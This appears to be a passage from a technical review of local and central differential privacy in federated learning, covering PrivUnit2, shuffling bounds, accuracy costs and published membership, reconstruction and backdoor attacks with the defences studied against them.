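
χ² = γ/(1 − γ)² · 1/(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

As privacy becomes stronger, the accuracy approaches that of a trusted server that adds Gaussian noise once. In one of the paper's experiments, γ is 0.95 and σ is 4.6, so 19 in 20 clients send only noise, and the noise that the rest add to each coordinate is several times larger than the whole update. With these settings, the index is about 89.

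With σ = 0.05, as in the summed-noise example, e^(1/σ²) is e⁴⁰⁰ and the index falls below 10⁻⁸⁵. The more specific analysis helps with very noisy reports but doesn't extend amplification to local epsilons in the hundreds. An observer of the shuffled reports could still test each one. Along the right candidate direction, a report from a client with an update of length 1 averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, while unrelated reports centre on 0, 20 standard deviations away. Summing the same reports gives a central ρ of 0.02, because the observer must then detect that contribution of 1 in noise with a standard deviation of 5. For model updates, showing outsiders only the sum matters far more than removing names from the reports.

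### Apple's search for frequent words

Shuffling bounds are more useful for counting. Chadha, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Heavy Hitter Detection using Federated Analytics*, look for words that many people type, which could improve a keyboard's suggestions. The search builds words from their beginnings. In each round:

1. The server sends out the beginnings that proved popular in the last round.
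2. Each phone picks one of its words with such a beginning and marks a slightly longer piece of it with a single 1 in a long list of zeros.
3. The phone flips entries of the list at random and sends the result.
4. An aggregation protocol adds up the lists, and the server keeps the pieces whose estimated counts stand out from the noise.

The team at Apple chose the central guarantee first. They then used a search procedure to find the largest local epsilon per round that still satisfies it, using the numerical shuffling bounds, and set no upper limit on the result. For 1.6 million devices, they obtained these values:

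| Central ε over all rounds | Local ε, one round | Local ε per round, four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.36 | 5.63 |
| 0.5 | 7.18 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 8.03 | 7.39 |

The central figures cover the whole search, but the local ones cover only one round. A phone that takes part in all four rounds at a central epsilon of 1 has a total local epsilon of up to 29.6 against an insider who can link its reports.

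At a local epsilon of 8.03, an observer who has narrowed the word down to two candidates could pick the wrong one as rarely as 0.03% of the time. As in the emoji example from Cyffers, the protection is much stronger against someone with no idea what the person typed. The experiments allowed up to ten million possible entries per round, and with that many, ordinary randomised response at this epsilon would return the true entry in only about one report in 3,300.

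Chadha and colleagues also tested central Gaussian noise and found more of the frequent words with it. They considered having each phone add part of this noise but rejected the option because of its "significantly worse local privacy guarantee". Apple's method found 3.2 times as many frequent words as TrieHH, an older method that has no local guarantee because it relies on sampling a small share of phones and ignoring rare entries.

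The design works because the noise in a count shrinks quickly as the local epsilon grows, roughly in proportion to e^(−ε₀/2). A local epsilon of 8 therefore gives good counts while staying within the range of the shuffling bound. PrivUnit2's error on a dense update falls more slowly, as 1/√ε₀. For the MNIST network at a local epsilon of 8, it would take a few hundred thousand reports per round just to reduce the error to the length of the update.

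### One guarantee towards the server, another towards third parties

In the 2026 framework of Auddy and colleagues, clients add all the noise, and every method in the paper must meet a preset guarantee of privacy from the server.

This guarantee and the separate one towards third parties both use Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, μ. It requires that telling two neighbouring datasets apart be at least as hard as telling a standard bell curve from the same curve shifted by μ. For Gaussian noise, ρ = μ²/2. A client with nᵢ records that clips each record's gradient to length B and takes part in K rounds adds noise with standard deviation

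σᵢ = 2B·√K/(μ·nᵢ).

Changing one record moves the client's average gradient by at most 2B/nᵢ, and the factor √K accounts for the privacy loss that accumulates over rounds. If m clients hold equal numbers of records, their noise combines as in the first example, and the privacy parameter towards third parties is μ/√m. A hundred hospitals that each guarantee μ = 2 towards the server therefore provide μ = 0.2 towards everyone else.

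These local values are far smaller than the 2018 ones because the guarantee is for one record and each hospital averages over many. For N records in total and d parameters, Auddy and colleagues show that the best achievable squared error is of order

d/N + m·d²/(N²μ²),

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is the ordinary error from limited data. The second is the cost of privacy, and it grows with the number of clients that must each hide their records from the server. It stays below the first if each client holds more than about d/μ² records. With a model of 1,000 parameters and μ = 1, a hospital would need about 1,000 patients. A phone whose entire contents count as one record can't meet this condition with a small μ.

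### When only some clients trust the server

*Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Differential Privacy* (Aldaghri, Mahdavifar and Beirami, 2021) describes hybrid models in which users choose whether to randomise their own data or send it to a trusted curator. Researchers have used a "blender" of the two groups to find popular items. Aldaghri and colleagues doubt that this approach suits federated learning, because it assumes that everyone's data comes from the same distribution and needs a lot of data from the users who choose local privacy.

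Their own method lets clients choose different privacy levels. The server takes those choices into account when weighting the updates, and each client then adapts the shared model to its own data. When 5% of clients opted out of differential privacy, performance improved by up to 9.27% compared with giving everyone the stricter protection. However, clients that kept differential privacy had models up to 3.49% worse on average than those that opted out. Unlike the blender, this method has clients choose how strong their protection is, not necessarily whom they trust.

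When clients' updates are summed, the noise from distrustful clients also protects the others from outsiders. If half of the 10,000 clients add noise of 0.05 and the rest send clipped updates without noise, the sum has noise of 3.5 and every client has a central ρ of 0.04. Only the clients that add noise have any protection from an insider who reads individual reports. The operator must still add central noise if it can't count on enough distrustful clients in each round.

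### Choosing between one noise and two

PrivUnit2 is the more accurate local mechanism, but for large models it makes the whole system less accurate. One example is the MNIST network with 10,000 clients, updates of length 1 and a local epsilon of 500 for the direction. Gaussian noise that meets this epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁹ has a standard deviation of 0.077.

| Design | Local noise in the average | Added central noise in the average |
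|---|---|---|
| Gaussian reports, no server noise | 1.4 | 0 |
| PrivUnit2 reports, server noise with z = 1 | 0.58 | 10.5 |
| PrivUnit2 reports, server noise with z = 7.7 | 0.58 | 81 |

The first and third designs have equally strong central guarantees. The summed Gaussian noise is 7.7 times the clip bound of 1, while the server in the third design needs a clip bound of 58 to fit the longer reports. PrivUnit2 with z = 1 is more accurate than the Gaussian design only when each round has more than about 700,000 clients.

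The Gaussian design doesn't necessarily protect less against reconstruction either. Its local ρ is 334 on the stricter comparison. If an attacker with a uniform prior tries to recover 1,500 features of an image to an accuracy of 0.7, the zCDP bound of Balle and colleagues limits the chance of success to about 2 in 100 million, compared with 7 in 1,000 under the PrivUnit2 bound. However, the Gaussian limit is an average over reports, while the PrivUnit2 limit holds for every report a phone could send. An operator that needs a limit for every report must use PrivUnit2 and, for large models, a separate central layer.

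A separate layer of noise is also necessary when too few honest clients take part to supply all of it, but this layer only has to make up the difference. If the sum requires a variance of 25 and the server can rely on 5,000 clients to add noise with a variance of 0.0025 each, the clients supply 12.5 and the server adds the other 12.5. The central guarantee then depends on the server for only half of the noise variance.

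Gboard's central noise has a standard deviation of seven times the clip bound, with 6,500 phones per round. If the phones each added an equal share of this noise instead, each phone's noise would have a standard deviation of 0.087 times the clip bound, and every report would have a local epsilon of about 410 at δ = 10⁻⁹. If the noise were independent in each round, accuracy would be the same as when the server adds the same total. But Gboard's DP-FTRL correlates the noise across rounds, and a phone in one round has no access to the noise other phones added earlier. The server therefore has to add the noise unless the phones can coordinate theirs across rounds.

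## What the two layers cost in accuracy

Bhowmick and colleagues tested the layered design in five experiments. With large local epsilons, the private models were almost as accurate as those trained with ordinary federated learning. With smaller epsilons, they could be much less accurate, although PrivUnit2's error is already of the best possible order. For the image and text models, the 2018 paper plots the accuracy gaps over the course of training but gives no final percentages, so readers can see which settings work better but not the exact loss.

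### The 2018 experiments

| Task | Trained parameters | Direction epsilon ε₁ | Simulated clients per round | Rounds | Central ε (δ = 10⁻⁹) | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated logistic regression | 500 | Most of a varying total | 1 | 100,000 | No central noise | 50 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3,274,634 | 50 to 500 | 200, with 100 images each | 100 | 1.9 | 20 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,068,298 | 100 to 5,000 | 75, with 500 images each | 200 | 1.76 | 20 |
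| Flickr photographs | 1,255,524 | 50 to 5,000 | 100, with 128 images each | Not stated | Not stated | 12 |
| Next word on Reddit | 13,352,875 | 100 to 10,000 | 200, with 1,000 sentences each | 200 | 3 | 20 |

The four neural-network experiments use a further local epsilon of 10 for the update's length.

The simulation trained a logistic regression model, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of features. It had 100,000 people, each with a random vector of 500 features, and training used each person once. The model did essentially no better than guessing, the equivalent of setting every parameter to zero, unless the total local epsilon was at least 62.5, one-eighth of the number of features. Other step sizes didn't help.

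That threshold is partly due to the difficulty of the task. The true parameter vector has length 4, so setting every parameter to zero gives a squared error of 16. The labels are close to coin flips, and by the standard large-sample formula even the best non-private estimate has a squared error of about 4d²/n = 10. At a local epsilon of 62.5, PrivUnit2 multiplies this by about six, and the resulting error of 60 is far worse than that of setting every parameter to zero. With ten million people instead of 100,000, the same calculation gives an error of 0.6, so the epsilon at which learning becomes possible depends on the number of people as well as on d.

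The neural networks worked with much smaller epsilons relative to their size. For the MNIST network, d/8 would be about 409,000, but the largest ε₁ in the experiment was 500. Each step of the simulation used one person's nearly random label, while each MNIST round combined 200 updates. Every update drew on 100 images of the same ten digits, so the updates had much more in common.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters. For Flickr, the team took ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the public ImageNet collection, and retrained only its last two layers to sort photographs into 100 classes. They counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the model's five highest-ranked classes. For Reddit, they trained a language model on Wikipedia and then adapted it to comments from November 2017.

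The Wikipedia model correctly predicted about 15.5% of the next words on Reddit before it was trained on any private data. A small gap between the private and non-private models could mean that private training worked well, or that there was little left to learn. A better measure would be the private model's improvement over 15.5% divided by the non-private model's improvement.

### Cohorts of 200 standing in for 20,000

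The central epsilons in the table are for a population of ten million phones and cohorts of 20,000 (MNIST) and 15,000 (CIFAR-10). Bhowmick and colleagues simulated only 200 and 75 clients, respectively, to save computation. They considered the smaller cohorts a fair substitute because McMahan and colleagues had found that cohort size hardly affects accuracy.

That finding came from training without local noise. With PrivUnit2, a larger cohort should improve accuracy, because averaging over more clients removes more of their noise. The experiments already used the central noise level of the larger cohorts, so the assumed deployment should have less random noise overall than the experiments had.

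However, none of the models trained for the 2018 paper achieves the central epsilon reported beside its accuracy. In the MNIST experiment, noise of 0.005 on an average over 200 clients is noise of 1 on their sum. The clip bound is 100, so the noise multiplier is 0.01 instead of 1. For CIFAR-10, the multiplier is 0.005.

The experiments also don't show how much accuracy an operator with fewer phones would lose by adding the central guarantee. At a noise multiplier of 1, the central noise in the MNIST average has a length of about 9 with 20,000 phones per round, 36 with 5,000, and 905 with 200. An operator with 200 phones per round would have to train with a hundred times the central noise that the experiment used.

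The simulated clients were also more alike than real ones. Each was a random batch from a single dataset, whereas one person's photographs or messages can differ greatly from another's. Updates computed from such different data can point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged, which shrinks the signal without reducing the noise.

### Where the accuracy goes

The 2018 experiments compare training with both layers to training with neither. They include no run with only the central layer, so they can't show how much accuracy is lost by adding the local layer to a system that already has central privacy. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the clip bound and central noise stayed fixed while the local epsilon, ε₁, changed, so any difference between the private curves comes from the local layer and the clipping that its long reports cause.

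The table shows each effect, calculated from the published CIFAR-10 settings. The calculation assumes that all 75 clients have the same update, of length 1, and leaves out the small error from randomising the length.

| ε₁ | Length of a report before clipping | Signal left after clipping | Local noise in the average | Central noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
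| 1,000 | 23 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 33 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 102 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Lowering ε₁ from 5,000 to 500 mostly adds local noise. Below 500, the local noise stops growing because the server shortens every report to the clip bound of 30. Lowering ε₁ further reduces the signal instead, and at ε₁ = 100 clipping removes 71% of it.

In every row the noise is longer than the signal, but the model can still learn because training lasts 200 rounds. If the useful direction stayed the same, the signal would add up to 200 times its one-round length, while independent noise would grow only by a factor of √200, or about 14. The total signal would then be 200 against noise of 34 at ε₁ = 5,000, and the two would be about equal at ε₁ = 100, at 59 and 57. The useful direction changes as the model improves, so the real advantage is smaller.

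Having too few clients increases both kinds of noise, but not equally. With the 15,000 phones assumed in the privacy calculation, the local noise in the table would fall to between 0.09 and 0.24. The central noise would remain at 2.1, because the experiment already used the noise level for a cohort of that size. In the deployment that the 2018 paper describes, nearly all the random error would therefore come from the central layer. The local layer would still indirectly cause much of that error, because its long reports force the server to use a high clip bound.

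### The statistical limits

Auddy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of any iterative federated method that keeps each record private from the server. The bound addresses whether a better algorithm would avoid the loss, which experiments can't show. Their error formula is d/N + m·d²/(N²μ²) for N records held by m clients. The second term is the error added by privacy, and it lacks the factor m when only the finished model needs protection.

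Suppose N = 100,000, d = 1,000 and μ = 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the three cases compare as follows:

| Who must not learn about a record | Ordinary error | Cost of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The server too, with 100 clients | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The server too, with 10,000 clients | 0.01 | 1 |

Hiding the records from outsiders adds about 1% to the error. Hiding them from the server as well doubles the error if the records are spread over 100 hospitals, and multiplies it by about 100 if they are spread over 10,000 phones.

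By the same theory, again ignoring constants and logarithms, a client with n records contributes about as much as n/(1 + d/(nμ²)) records would without privacy. At μ = 1 and d = 1,000, this effective number of records is about 9,100 for a hospital with 10,000 patients, 500 for one with 1,000 patients, and 0.1 for a phone with ten records. Combining many small clients doesn't make up for this loss, because each must add enough noise to hide a record among only a few others.

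Accuracy still depends on the choice of algorithm. If clients train to completion on their own data and the server averages the results once, each small client's model has a bias that averaging doesn't remove. With a fixed number of parameters, this method stays near the limit only while the number of clients is below about √N, or 1,000 for a million records. FedNewton, which Auddy and colleagues propose, adds a round in which each client corrects the average using the curvature of its own error function. This raises the maximum number of clients to about N^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million records.

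More training can also reduce accuracy, because for a fixed total privacy guarantee, each extra round requires more noise in every round. In the simulations, the error first fell as the number of iterations grew and then rose again. These results assume an error function with a single minimum, as in logistic regression, so they don't directly apply to neural networks.

### Recent results for single records

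In 2025, Behnia and colleagues measured the accuracy of L-RDP, their method in which clients use fixed batch sizes and add Gaussian noise. They trained image classifiers with ten clients and a total ε from 2 to 10. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, accuracy was 89.4% at ε = 2 and 89.7% at ε = 10, compared with 89.9% without privacy. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.4% over the same range.

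Two standard ways of calculating the noise required only about half as much as L-RDP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, L-RDP reached 83.5% accuracy and the standard methods 84.1%, so roughly doubling the noise lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. This fits the theory for clients with thousands of records, where the noise needed to hide one record is small compared with what the records have in common.

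These epsilons apply to one record, while the 2018 design's 510 applies to a client's whole update, so the lower values don't necessarily mean stronger privacy. Under the general rule for group privacy, a pure record-level epsilon of 10 becomes 10,000 for the whole dataset of a client with 1,000 records, and a guarantee with a δ weakens further. Neither paper tests the other's kind of guarantee, so their accuracies don't show which method is better.

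Accuracy drops sharply when record-level budgets are very small. *Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026) gave each client its own epsilon between 0 and 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵, and selected ten clients per round. When the server chose clients in proportion to dataset size, the model recognised only 28.02% of MNIST digits if every client had a similar range of digits. If each client had only some of the digits, accuracy fell to 14.92%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

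Their remedy is to select clients with larger datasets and larger epsilons more often. The averages then contain less noise, and clients selected less often can add less noise each time because they spread their budgets over fewer rounds. Accuracy rose to 68.71% on evenly mixed data and 67.63% on the most uneven data. On CIFAR-10, where 70% of clients had epsilons around 10 and the rest around 0.5, the gain was about ten percentage points.

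The server gives more weight to people who accept weaker privacy, so the model may fit everyone else less well, and average accuracy may not show this. The low baseline could also be higher at the same small budgets, because Xu, Zhang and Huang calculate the accumulated privacy loss with a simple formula that requires about twice as much noise as zCDP accounting does at these epsilons.

Li and colleagues report that LaDP-FL improves accuracy by 103% on average over earlier methods. That is a relative gain, and some of it comes from leaving layers without noise, which changes what the method protects. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much protection against insiders reduces accuracy.

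### Noise that cancels in the sum

When clients randomise independently, strong protection against the server leaves much more noise in the sum than protection against outsiders requires. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 5 is enough to protect the sum from outsiders. If 10,000 clients each add that much, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 500. *Beyond LDP-FL* (2026) proves that locally private federated learning has this kind of redundancy, and proposes that clients add noise in pairs that cancel when the server combines the reports.

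Yang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation*, built a similar scheme. It works as follows:

1. Each client agrees on secret random values with several partners. One partner in each pair adds the shared value and the other subtracts it.
2. Each client also adds a small amount of independent noise.
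3. The server adds up the reports. The paired values cancel, and the independent noise remains to protect the sum.

The server also disguises the model before sending it out, so that clients can train it without learning its true parameters. Yang and colleagues compared the full scheme with a simulated version in which the noise went directly onto the exact average. These are their accuracies at a record-level epsilon of 3:

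| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 84.60% | 53.58% |
| Simulated central noise | 84.21% | 51.03% |
| Cancelling noise plus independent noise | 83.15% | 50.64% |
| HybridAlpha, an earlier method | 67.13% | 47.86% |
| TP-SMC, an earlier method | 65.66% | 48.98% |

Central privacy lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 percentage points, and protecting individual reports lowered it by about one more. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, central privacy accounted for most of the loss. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing one layer with two. None of them trains the same model with PrivUnit2 alone, with server noise alone and with both, with the epsilons held fixed, so it remains unclear how much accuracy an operator loses by adding the 2018 local layer to an existing central one.

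The comparison is weaker on privacy than on accuracy. The scheme's theorem for sparsely connected clients requires at least 22 partners per client when there are 100 clients, and 63 if δ is 10⁻⁵, but the experiments with 100 clients used only five. With five partners, a term in the theorem's formula divides by zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee. A separate theorem covers small groups in which every client is paired with every other.

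Both theorems also describe a single aggregation, while the models trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The epsilon of 3 may therefore apply to each round rather than the whole training, in which case the total epsilon would be much larger.

Even with enough partners, the cancelling scheme's protection differs from PrivUnit2's. A PrivUnit2 report stays private even if every other client colludes with the server. In the cancelling scheme, if a client's partners reveal the values they share with it, the server can subtract those values from the client's report, leaving only the small independent noise. The scheme gains accuracy by trusting other clients to keep secrets, so the gain doesn't contradict the limits for clients that protect themselves independently.

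### How operators can reduce the loss

Larger cohorts reduce both local and central noise, as long as the population grows with them so that each phone's chance of taking part doesn't rise.

Training on public data first can reduce the private training a model needs, so privacy loss accumulates over fewer rounds. Behnia and colleagues adapted BERT, a language model trained on public text, to three tasks in only five rounds with ten clients. At a record-level epsilon of 10, it reached 85.8% on recognising duplicate questions, 85.4% on matching questions with answers and 88.4% on judging the sentiment of film reviews. These figures were at most about 1.3 percentage points below those obtained with the standard noise calculations.

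A pretrained model also lets the operator leave most parameters unchanged, which reduces d. In PrivUnit2, the report length grows with √d and the required central noise grows with d. Of the 1.26 million parameters in the Flickr experiment, only 204,900 belong to the final layer, which turns 2,048 image features into scores for 100 classes. Training only that layer would make the reports about 2.5 times shorter and the central noise about six times smaller at the same ε₁.

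The reduction would be even larger for the Reddit model. Its core has 526,336 parameters, and the other 12.8 million belong to tables that convert 25,003 words and symbols into vectors and back. Bhowmick and colleagues trained both the core and the tables. Keeping the tables fixed would make reports five times shorter and reduce the central noise by a factor of 25. A model with fixed tables might adapt less well to Reddit's vocabulary, so an operator would have to test whether the reduction in noise outweighs that loss.

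Compressing updates helps accuracy less than reducing the number of trained parameters. If each client uses its own random projection, as in ProjUnit, its report takes less bandwidth, but the local error is still of order d/ε. The server must also rebuild the full vectors before adding them, so the central noise doesn't shrink.

If all clients in a round share one projection, the server can add its noise in the smaller space. But every client's update then loses the same directions, and averaging over more clients doesn't recover them. For the MNIST network with 20,000 clients, ε₁ = 500 and a noise multiplier of 1, a shared random projection onto a fifth of the dimensions would reduce the central noise from 5.2 to 2.3. It would also add a projection error of 2.0, for a combined error of about 3.1.

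## What attacks have shown about each layer

An experiment measures what one particular attacker learned, which may be less than the limit a privacy guarantee sets for all attackers. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) reported the first experiments to compare local and central privacy in federated learning. It tested membership inference, backdoors (in which a dishonest client trains the model to make a chosen mistake) and property inference (in which an attacker looks for facts about a client's data that are unrelated to the model's task).

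Their central method protects a client's whole contribution, as the layered design does. In their local method, each client adds noise to its gradients as it trains. This gives only record-level privacy, so the local epsilons below are not comparable with the 2018 values.

### Membership and property inference

Naseri and colleagues tested membership inference on the CIFAR-100 photographs, shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital discharge records (Texas100), dividing each dataset equally among four clients. The attacker was either the server or one of the clients, and could interfere with training so that the other clients' responses revealed more. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

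| Dataset | Measure | No privacy | Local, ε = 8.6 | Central, ε = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Model accuracy | 82% | 68% | 69% |
| | Attack by server | 91% | 53% | Not tested |
| | Attack by client | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Purchase100 | Model accuracy | 84% | 65% | 70% |
| | Attack by server | 82% | 62% | Not tested |
| | Attack by client | 68% | 54% | 55% |
| Texas100 | Model accuracy | 56% | 48% | 45% |
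| | Attack by server | 71% | 59% | Not tested |
| | Attack by client | 66% | 58% | 52% |

Both methods brought the attacks much closer to random guessing, but the models lost 8 to 19 percentage points of accuracy. Differences of a few points between attacks mean little. On CIFAR-100 with local noise, for example, a server that only watched scored 58%, while one that interfered scored 53%. The team did not test the server's attack against central privacy because that method assumes a trusted server.

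The central epsilon of 5.8 is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of these models. Hiding one of only four clients takes a great deal of noise. By the zCDP formula, the noise accumulated over training in a model with a million parameters would have a norm about 200 times that of the largest possible accumulated signal. A model trained with that much noise could not reach 69% accuracy on a task with 100 classes. The attack results still apply to the models the team trained, but they probably don't show what a central epsilon of 5.8 achieves.

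Neither layer stopped property inference. In this experiment, the model learned to classify faces by gender, and the attacker tried to infer the race of people in one client's photographs. Noise that hides a single photograph does not hide a property shared by many of them. Central privacy should hide such a property, but with ten clients and ε = 4.7, the model classified only 57% of faces correctly. At ε = 8.1, the model's accuracy rose to 83%, but the attack's score fell only from 87% to 85%.

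### What an attack's accuracy says about epsilon

A successful attack gives a lower limit on epsilon. As in the two-candidate test, ε-differential privacy keeps the average error rate at or above 1/(1 + e^ε). If half of the tested records are members and the attacker classifies a share a of them correctly, turning that limit round gives

ε ≥ log(a/(1 − a)).

The attack on CIFAR-100 without noise, which was 91% accurate, therefore shows a leak equivalent to an epsilon of at least 2.3. The attack on Purchase100 with local noise was 62% accurate, which shows an epsilon of at least 0.5. The stated guarantee for Purchase100 was an epsilon of 8.6, which would allow an accuracy of 99.98%. The true leak could be anywhere between 0.5 and 8.6, and the experiment can't lower the upper limit because a better attack might score higher.

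The number of trials also limits what an attack can demonstrate. An attacker who makes no mistakes in 1,000 trials has shown, with about 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.3%, which corresponds to an epsilon of at least 5.8. A million trials without a mistake would raise that lower bound only to 12.7. Counting mistakes can't distinguish a local epsilon of 50 from one of 500, so this kind of test is little help in choosing a setting for PrivUnit2.

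### Reconstruction without noise

Naseri and colleagues left reconstruction to later work. The usual reconstruction attack starts from a random image, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the image until its update resembles the observed one. Early demonstrations recovered recognisable photographs, but often from small networks or under training conditions that made the attack easier. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found the published attacks impractical when clients update their batch-normalisation statistics, the averages many image networks use to rescale their internal signals. They then built an attack that works in that setting.

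Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, went further and judged these attacks "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible" in practical systems. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion for image classifiers and object detectors. Even when they gave the attacker the correct labels and each update came from a single image, reconstruction appeared improbable in modern configurations optimised for performance. Of the three object detectors they tried, only YOLOv8-nano was vulnerable, and only when clients trained it in a mode normally used for making predictions.

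Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that an attacker might be able to reconstruct patient information from the model weights, and the providers did not extend the project. However, the model was trained on tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues don't claim that their results for images apply to such data.

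Valadi and colleagues' conclusion also excludes servers that alter the model and attackers who have trained an image generator on similar data. It also covers only attacks that search for a matching image. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) calculates the images directly. As in the linear example at the start of this subject, it divides a gradient by one of its own entries to recover the data. If only one image in a batch activates a particular neuron in the first layer, the division recovers that image exactly. Subtracting that image's contribution can leave another neuron with only one image, which can then be recovered the same way.

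The table gives the share of images that an observer recovered without altering the model.

| Dataset | 64 images in the update | 128 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The conditions favoured the attacker. The network had only two layers, its first layer connected every pixel to every neuron, and the client took a single training step from freshly initialised weights, whereas phones usually take many. The experiments also used no noise. Still, they show that averaging over a hundred images is not enough protection. Earlier attacks of this kind recovered only about half of such a batch, even when the server controlled the model.

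The average recovery rate does not show that some images are at greater risk than others. A related attack recovered 61 of the 256 images in one batch. It recovered the unusual images first because they activate neurons that most images leave inactive. A client whose data is unlike everyone else's may be exposed even if the attack fails on most of the batch.

Attackers may also need less background information than earlier work assumed. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, found that an attacker who doesn't know the batch size can moderately overestimate it, which generally improves the reconstruction or makes it no worse.

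### How noise changes reconstruction

Many tests add Gaussian noise to an update without first limiting the update's length. These tests can show how noise degrades an attack, but they can't give an epsilon because the size of the change that the noise must hide is unknown. *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (2024) corrected this by normalising the gradients before adding noise. Reconstruction then got worse as epsilon fell, as the theory predicts.

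The amount of noise needed depends on the attack. *Is Diffusion Model Safe?* (2024) tested attacks that try to recover photographs of faces from noised gradients. An early search-based attack failed completely. An attack that used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, succeeded at noise levels of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, because the generator has learned what faces look like and can remove some of the noise. An operator who had tested only the older attack would have concluded that the noise was sufficient.

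An attack can also fail because of numerical error. Valadi and colleagues found that, for YOLOv8-nano, the quantity the attacker tries to minimise differs by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between a blank starting image and the correct one. Single-precision arithmetic can't resolve differences this small, so the attack fails even where the information is present. To distinguish such failures from real protection, they check at each step along the path to the true image whether moving towards it improves the match more than moving in a random direction.

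*Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) measured the effect of noise on an attacker with realistic knowledge of images. The attack uses a diffusion model to remove the noise from a noised copy of the target. Its success changed abruptly with the signal-to-noise ratio, μ. At μ of 5 or less, the reconstructions were unrelated to the original. The paper calls the theoretical limit on reconstruction "overly pessimistic" because it allows for an attacker who already has a set of 256 candidates that includes the target.

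This threshold is not very reassuring for the local layer. Gaussian reports with a local epsilon of 500 have noise of 0.077 for an update of length 1, which makes μ about 13. If a server could make the update a copy of the image, μ would be above the range where the study found good protection against this attack.

None of these experiments attacks a PrivUnit2 report. For the MNIST network at ε₁ = 500, the noise in each coordinate of such a report is about 58 times a typical coordinate of the true update, so methods that divide one entry by another would fail on an ordinary model. The report could still leak severely even if reconstruction fails, because an insider who already has the right candidate can confirm it by combining all 3.27 million coordinates.

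### When the server sends a manipulated model

The insider in the 2018 design reads reports but doesn't change the training. An attacker who controls the server can choose the model that clients train, and so influence what their updates contain. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) first tested the membership attack that Naseri and colleagues used, on clients that added no noise. A server that only watched identified members with 79.2% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 82.1% when the server interfered, and to 87.3% when it also isolated the target client from the others.

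By 2022, a dishonest server could do much better. In *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2022) needed only one training step to tell whether a particular image was among a client's thousands. The few apparent mistakes led them to discover duplicate images in two standard datasets. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also altered the model, changing mainly the first layer's offsets, and raised the recovery rate for batches of 300 ImageNet images from 12% to 98% without additional data.

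Local noise makes these attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2023) considers a server that adjusts the model to test whether a client holds a particular record, and notes that a server can realistically collect data similar to the clients' own. In *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025), a server that designed part of the model reconstructed images from a single clipped and noised update at a nominal epsilon of 10. Five earlier attacks failed on the same updates. The reconstructions got worse with smaller epsilons and larger batches.

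That epsilon of 10 gives much weaker protection than it appears to, because the noise formula divides by the number of records a client holds. With 1,000 records, the noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.002 for updates of length up to 10. Even at a local epsilon of 500, Gaussian noise that hides a whole update of this length would be nearly 400 times larger. The experiment shows that record-level noise can leave images recoverable, but not that the 2018 design would fail in the same way.

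PrivUnit2's guarantee holds even if the server manipulates the model, as long as the phone runs the correct randomiser, because the local epsilon covers every possible update. The server can still choose what the report reveals within that limit. For example, it could send a model for which a sensitive yes-or-no fact determines the direction of the update. At ε₁ = 500, one report would disclose that fact about 99% of the time. The server could also send a small model, whose reports contain less noise. The practical protection against reconstruction therefore depends on phones accepting only models of an approved design and size. Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect some manipulations by inspecting the model or its gradients.

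The central layer protects against an untrusted server only if enough honest clients add the noise and the server can see nothing but the sum of their noisy updates.

### Dishonest clients

The 2022 study also presented differential privacy as a defence against backdoors. In one test, 2,400 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, with 24 clients in each round. One of them was dishonest and taught the model to read any image with a white pixel in the corner as a zero.

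| Defence | Backdoor works | Accuracy on the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clip bound of 5, no noise | 37% | about 90% |
| Clip bound of 3, no noise | 7% | about 90% |
| Local, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

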